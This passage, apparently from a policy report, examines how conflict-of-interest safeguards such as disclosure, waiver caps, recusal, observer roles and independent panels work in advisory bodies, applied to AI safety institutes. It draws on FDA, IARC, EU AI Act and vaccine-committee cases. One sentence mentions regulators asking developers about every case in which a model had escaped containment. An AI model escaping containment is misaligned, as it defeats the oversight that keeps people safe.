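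The draft guide on uplift would be a good place to start because it is still open for comment. A researcher could save the draft now, publish the method of analysis before the final version appears, and ask commenters for copies of what they submitted. The consortium's internal papers would be harder to get. US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold records of internal deliberations, and the statute on cooperative research agreements lets a federal laboratory protect commercially valuable results for up to five years. Without those papers, the study would cover written requests but miss any test that staff dropped because they expected a developer to object.

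## Which safeguards reduce bias and keep the expertise?

An institute can keep most of what companies know if it takes evidence from them and leaves the decisions to people with no stake in the result. Agencies have tried many ways of doing this, but researchers have tested few of them well. Disclosure, the cheapest and most common safeguard, can make advice worse.

| Safeguard | Decisions it mainly protects | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
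|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Test, threshold | Paperwork | Mixed |
| Recusal | Threshold, publication | The member's knowledge | Small effect on votes |
| Limit on members with conflicts | Test, threshold | Harder recruitment | Weak |
| Balanced seats | Harm, test, threshold | Slower agreement | Moderate |
| Paid public-interest members | Harm, threshold | Fees | Very little |
| Published minutes and dissents | Test, threshold, publication | Less candour | Indirect |
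| Separate body to set the agenda | Harm | Staff time and delay | Mostly argument |

Access to models is missing from the second column because none of these safeguards can make a developer hand one over.

### When disclosure backfires

Advisers disclose their interests so that listeners can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether listeners do, and how advisers respond, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The fullest account is Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title.

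In the experiment, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar from about three feet away for ten seconds and then made their own estimate. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates, as did some advisers, while other advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. In the second group of advisers, only some suggestions carried a printed note about how the adviser was paid. Every adviser also recorded a private best guess, so the researchers could measure exaggeration.

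| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion above adviser's private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Advisers' suggestions rose by $4, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel free to mislead someone who has been warned.

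The jar experiment overstates the harm to estimators, because people tended to guess too low even when advisers had no conflict, so marking down a suggestion often moved them further from the truth. A second experiment, with 261 people and real house prices, largely avoided this problem. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 on average when it was not disclosed and $255,000 when they had to disclose it, compared with about $204,000 from advisers without a conflict. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) also reports further studies that examined both explanations for why advisers exaggerate.

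Other experiments found that disclosure helps, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in lab experiments where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They also conclude that disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

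An AI safety institute is better placed to judge advice than a student who has ten seconds to look at a jar. Its staff know the subject, deal with the same companies for years and can check some of what they hear. They already know who employs an OpenAI engineer, so disclosure would tell them more about less obvious ties, such as a professor's research grant from a developer or a consultancy's work installing a developer's models. Disclosure also helps outsiders, since Lurie and Pham-Kanter could not have studied conflicts at the FDA without the members' declarations. An institute should therefore publish its advisers' interests, but it should not expect this alone to remove bias.

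### The 2007 limit on waivers

In September 2007 the US Congress tightened the rules for FDA advisory committees after bad publicity about members' ties to drug companies. According to *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009), a report for Congress, the law kept members out of meetings that could affect their own or their close family's finances, unless the FDA needed their expertise and granted a waiver. The agency could let a member vote or only take part without voting (statute, as printed by the US Government Publishing Office). The statute also capped the share of members with waivers and similar exceptions, and lowered the cap each year, to three-quarters of the 2007 level by 2012.

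The FDA then struggled to fill its committees. Gaffney (2012) reports in *FDA Retreats From Earlier Advocacy of COI Rule Changes* that a quarter of the seats were empty in January 2011 and 19 per cent that October, against a goal of 10 per cent. The vacancy rate reached 24 per cent again during the 2012 fiscal year, according to the Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. Drug companies and some members of Congress blamed the conflict rules and a shortage of independent experts.

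The cap itself can't have caused many of the vacancies. In a letter quoting the FDA's own figures, the watchdog group POGO (2011) pointed out that the cap for fiscal 2010 was about 13 per cent of members, while the agency was granting waivers to fewer than 5 per cent. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA's About-Face on Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2012) reported a reversal in February 2012, when the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, admitted that "we are not bumping up against our cap". Its publisher, Public Citizen, had campaigned for strict rules. The law could still have caused vacancies if staff stopped approaching candidates with financial ties or if candidates disliked the paperwork. These vacancy rates all date from after the law, so we can't tell from them how many vacancies it caused.

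The effect on expertise is also disputed. The consultancy ERG studied 16 committees for the FDA in 2007 and found that members with waivers appeared significantly more qualified than those without. FDAnews' *Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest May Be Unavoidable* reports that their median financial interest was only $14,500, and that members with more expertise did not have larger interests. If so, the FDA could exclude people with large interests and lose little expertise, but it would lose more by banning all interests. Several public interest groups reanalysed the study and told the FDA that it could easily find qualified people without conflicts, according to FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007).

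Evidence that the limit reduced bias is weak. The Searle Civil Justice Institute, a research centre at George Mason University, examined 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012. It found that 64.2 per cent of experts with conflicts of interest and 62.6 per cent of those without supported the drug, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2007 law had no apparent effect on how the remaining members with conflicts voted. The centre's overseers included lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The study may also have missed the effect that Pham-Kanter found, which appeared only among members whose only ties were to the sponsor.

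The political scientist Susan Moffitt found that drugs reviewed by committees without waivers had significantly fewer safety alerts later, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. That favours strict rules, but the FDA may need waivers most often for new and specialised drugs, which could be riskier whoever reviews them. Congress removed the cap on waivers in 2012.

### Votes, seats and minutes

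Recusal means that a member with a conflict stays out of a decision. Lurie and colleagues found that only 1 per cent of FDA advisers recused themselves from 2001 to 2004. More recusals would probably have changed few recommendations. When the Searle institute removed every vote by a member with a conflict, five recommendations changed across 416 drugs, in no consistent direction. Recusal also suits a decision about one company's product better than a decision about a general method. An OpenAI engineer can leave the room while a task group discusses GPT-6 Astra, but a rule on how to test all models affects every developer in the group, and they can't all recuse themselves.

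The evidence for balancing seats is stronger. In Karty's survey, balance was associated with more effective committees, and EPA's two sets of advisers on particle pollution gave different answers to the same question. But a seat's label is a poor guide to how its holder will vote. In the Searle figures, consumer representatives were 22 per cent less likely than experts to support a drug, while patient representatives were 34 per cent more likely. Consumer representatives with financial ties supported drugs more often than those without (69 per cent against 56 per cent), although the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. A task group that wanted critics of the industry would need to check each candidate's funding.

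Public-interest members also need time for advisory work, and small organisations have little to spare. Paying five of them $800 a day for 20 days a year would cost an institute $80,000, about half of one per cent of the US institute's $15 million budget. Nobody appears to have tested whether paid members change the advice. An agency might also pay people it finds agreeable, or later use the payments against members, as EPA did when it barred its own grant holders from its advisory committees.

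Published minutes and dissents let outsiders compare what members asked for with what the institute did. But Karty found that openness made committees somewhat less effective, and a developer won't describe an unfixed security flaw in a public transcript. An institute could publish the reasons for each decision and any signed dissent while withholding the dangerous details. NIST would first have to relax its limits on members' public statements.

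### Companies in the room without a vote

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has separated giving evidence from judging it more strictly than the FDA has. For each review, IARC gathers a working group of scientists to decide how strong the evidence is that a substance or activity can cause cancer. Members must be free of conflicting interests. An expert who has important knowledge but also a conflict can attend as an "invited specialist", who may answer questions but may not draft the text on cancer data or take part in the classification. Companies may send scientists as observers, who can speak with the chair's permission but cannot vote.

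IARC also has safeguards for how it chooses subjects. Anyone can nominate a subject for review, and a separate advisory group recommends priorities. Reviewers rely on publicly available studies, so a company can't persuade them with data that nobody else can read, as some companies did by telephone with the committee on factory air.

Critics have attacked IARC from both sides. In 2002 its former director Lorenzo Tomatis accused it of becoming too soft on industry, and it tightened its rules in the following years. Louder complaints came after March 2015, when a working group classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, had an observer at the meeting. The EU's food safety agency and the EPA reached more reassuring conclusions, partly from unpublished company studies that IARC's rules excluded. Reuters later reported that the group's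 chairman had known of unpublished results from a large study of American farm workers that found no link to cancer. Critics also objected to an invited specialist, Christopher Portier, who had ties to an environmental group and later worked for lawyers suing Monsanto.

IARC judges only whether something can cause cancer, and leaves governments to decide how much exposure is too much. It put processed meat in the same category as tobacco because the evidence that each causes cancer is strong, although tobacco kills far more people.

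No one has run the same review with company scientists voting, so the case for the design is mainly theoretical. An AI safety institute could easily let company scientists observe without voting, but relying only on public evidence would exclude most of what developers know. It would do better to accept private data only if its own staff can check them.

### The EU's scientific panel

EU law separates company representatives from independent experts in two groups that advise on the AI Act. The Commission appointed both groups on 1 June 2026. Companies sit with academics and civil society groups on the Advisory Forum, which has 174 members (MLex, *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement*, 2026). But they have no seats on the scientific panel, whose 60 independent experts concentrate on general-purpose models (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*,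 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members, during their two-year term, from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members declare their own relevant interests and those of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. It also pays members who write or contribute to opinions that the AI Office requests. Companies can give evidence at hearings, and the public can see who took part and what the panel concluded.

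The panel can begin some work on its own initiative. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and a third of the members can back a request for information from a developer. With 60 members, an alert needs 31 votes and a request needs 20. The AI Office can refuse the request.

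Most members are academics, and the rest come from the public sector, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair. Other members include Yoshua Bengio and two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. People who have left a developer bring some inside knowledge without a current employee's interest in the company, although that knowledge quickly goes out of date.

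Some critics consider the independence rule too weak. Before the appointments, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) warned that AI companies fund so much academic work that officials can't manage conflicts of interest and must exclude them. The Commission's first draft required experts to have no conflict of interest, but the final version requires only independence from providers (LexisNexis, *EU AI Act secondary legislation*, 2025). For comparison, the EU's food safety agency places unconditional restrictions on experts who work for the food industry or hold investments in it (EFSA, *Trusted science*).

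It is also unclear how the rule treats an expert whose organisation works with a developer. Marius Hobbhahn, a member, co-founded Apollo Research, which published a joint study with OpenAI in 2025. The rule does not expressly cover people whose funders also invested in AI companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported this kind of conflict at a separate United Nations panel on AI.

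In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, worried more about lost expertise. Governments had insisted that the panel include at least one expert from each EU country with a suitable applicant, and that four-fifths of its members come from the EU and its close partners. He doubted that the smallest countries could each supply someone who understood the most advanced models. He also thought that research grants or testing contracts from industry need not disqualify a member, as long as enough others had no such ties.

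A panel without company members can still draw its members from a small group of researchers, whose shared training can narrow the range of harms they choose to measure, much as a shared commercial interest can. Three members work at one Cambridge research centre and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

The panel's early work suggests that excluding companies has not so far produced a very different agenda. In autumn 2026 members contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment. On 23 November they discussed work on evaluation; cyber risk; manipulation and "socio-technical risks"; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second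 regular meeting*. These topics are close to the compulsory list in the EU code and to what the institutes already test. However, the AI Office helped to set this agenda, and it has invited members to propose topics.

An imperfect definition of independence is better than none. The White House accord of September 2026 promises outside auditors for AI developers, but Desai (2026), whose firm sells such audits, complains in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't specify who qualifies or how they should handle conflicts of interest.

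### Conflict rules as a political weapon

On 9 June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should get which vaccines. He said persistent conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp.

That complaint once had some basis. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found in 2025 that about 43 per cent of the vaccine committee's members reported a conflict in 2000, compared with 5 per cent in 2024. Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding, and committee rules already barred members from voting on vaccines in which they had an interest. Kennedy had claimed earlier that year that 97 per cent of members had conflicts, but that figure was the share of advisers' disclosure forms with something missing in a 2009 inspector general's report.

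Kennedy himself gave another reason for removing the members, writing that the administration could not otherwise appoint a majority until 2028. He named eight replacements within two days, and one withdrew before the first meeting. At least two of the new members had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against a vaccine maker, a financial interest opposed to the company's.

In June 2025 the new committee voted against flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal, and in December it voted 8–3 to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. Susan Monarez, whom the administration had dismissed as head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told the Senate that Kennedy had demanded she approve the committee's recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied this. Medical societies sued, and the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine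 schedule. Several states formed alliances to issue their own advice.

An official concerned about conflicts of interest would remove only the members who have them and apply the same test to their replacements, but Kennedy did neither. A rule that lets a minister dismiss a whole committee for conflicts, without evidence about each member, gives the minister control of the advice. An AI safety institute faces the same risk, especially if its instructions already change with the government.

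### One task group, from topic to published test

Suppose the US institute wanted a task group to develop a test of users' dependence on chatbots, a subject that developers have a commercial reason to avoid.

| Decision | What companies do | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Nominate topics | Independent panel | Mostly argument |
| Test | Supply data and criticise the draft | Institute staff | Mostly evidence |
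| Risk threshold | Estimate costs | Independent panel | Evidence on the order of steps, argument on who decides |
| Access | Agree or refuse | Developer | Argument |
| Publication | Correct errors | Institute staff | Argument |

A separate panel of nine paid members would choose the topic. None would have a current tie to a developer, and they might include a psychiatrist, a teacher, a security specialist and a former developer employee. Anyone could nominate a harm, including OpenAI or a parents' group. The panel would publish its ranking and explain each rejection. IARC and the EU offer precedents, but no study shows that such a panel chooses topics better.

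Institute staff would then draft the test before hearing from companies. They might follow 10,000 volunteers for three months, with half using an ordinary chatbot and the other half using the same chatbot without its companion features. At the end, they would count how many people in each group had tried and failed to cut down their use.

Developers would criticise the draft at a hearing and in writing. A developer might object that the test counts heavy use for work as dependence. Staff could check this by separating work conversations from social ones in the usage records. The evidence for consulting companies is strongest at this step, since Li's reviewers judged work close to their own more accurately, despite their bias. Staff could give less weight to any claim that a developer refused to support with data.

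Suppose 6 per cent of users of the ordinary chatbot couldn't cut down, compared with 4 per cent of the others. Statisticians could put the plausible difference at about 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points, but the panel would have to decide whether one extra dependent user in fifty is too many. Each member would write down a limit before the study began and before hearing any company's figure.

The order matters because people find it hard to ignore a number they have heard. In another experiment in Cain's thesis, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50 per cent too high or too low. Some were warned that the figure came from someone trying to mislead them. The warning made no significant difference, and their answers still moved towards the figure. Members could revise their limits after companies had explained the costs, but they would publish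 both versions.

The developer would still control access. The institute could publicly name any company that refused access, or ask volunteers to donate their chat histories. Donated histories would be weaker evidence, because people who choose a companion chatbot may already be lonelier than those who don't. A legal power to demand access would solve more of the problem than any change to the task group.

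Companies would have ten working days before publication to point out factual errors and security risks. They couldn't block or delay the report, but staff would publish the companies' objections with it. Panel members who disagreed with the threshold could sign a dissent.

Finally, panel members would need fixed terms, and an official who removed a member would have to publish a reason specific to that person. This rule might not stop a determined minister, but it would have required Kennedy to name a conflict for each of the 17 members he removed, most of whom had reported none.
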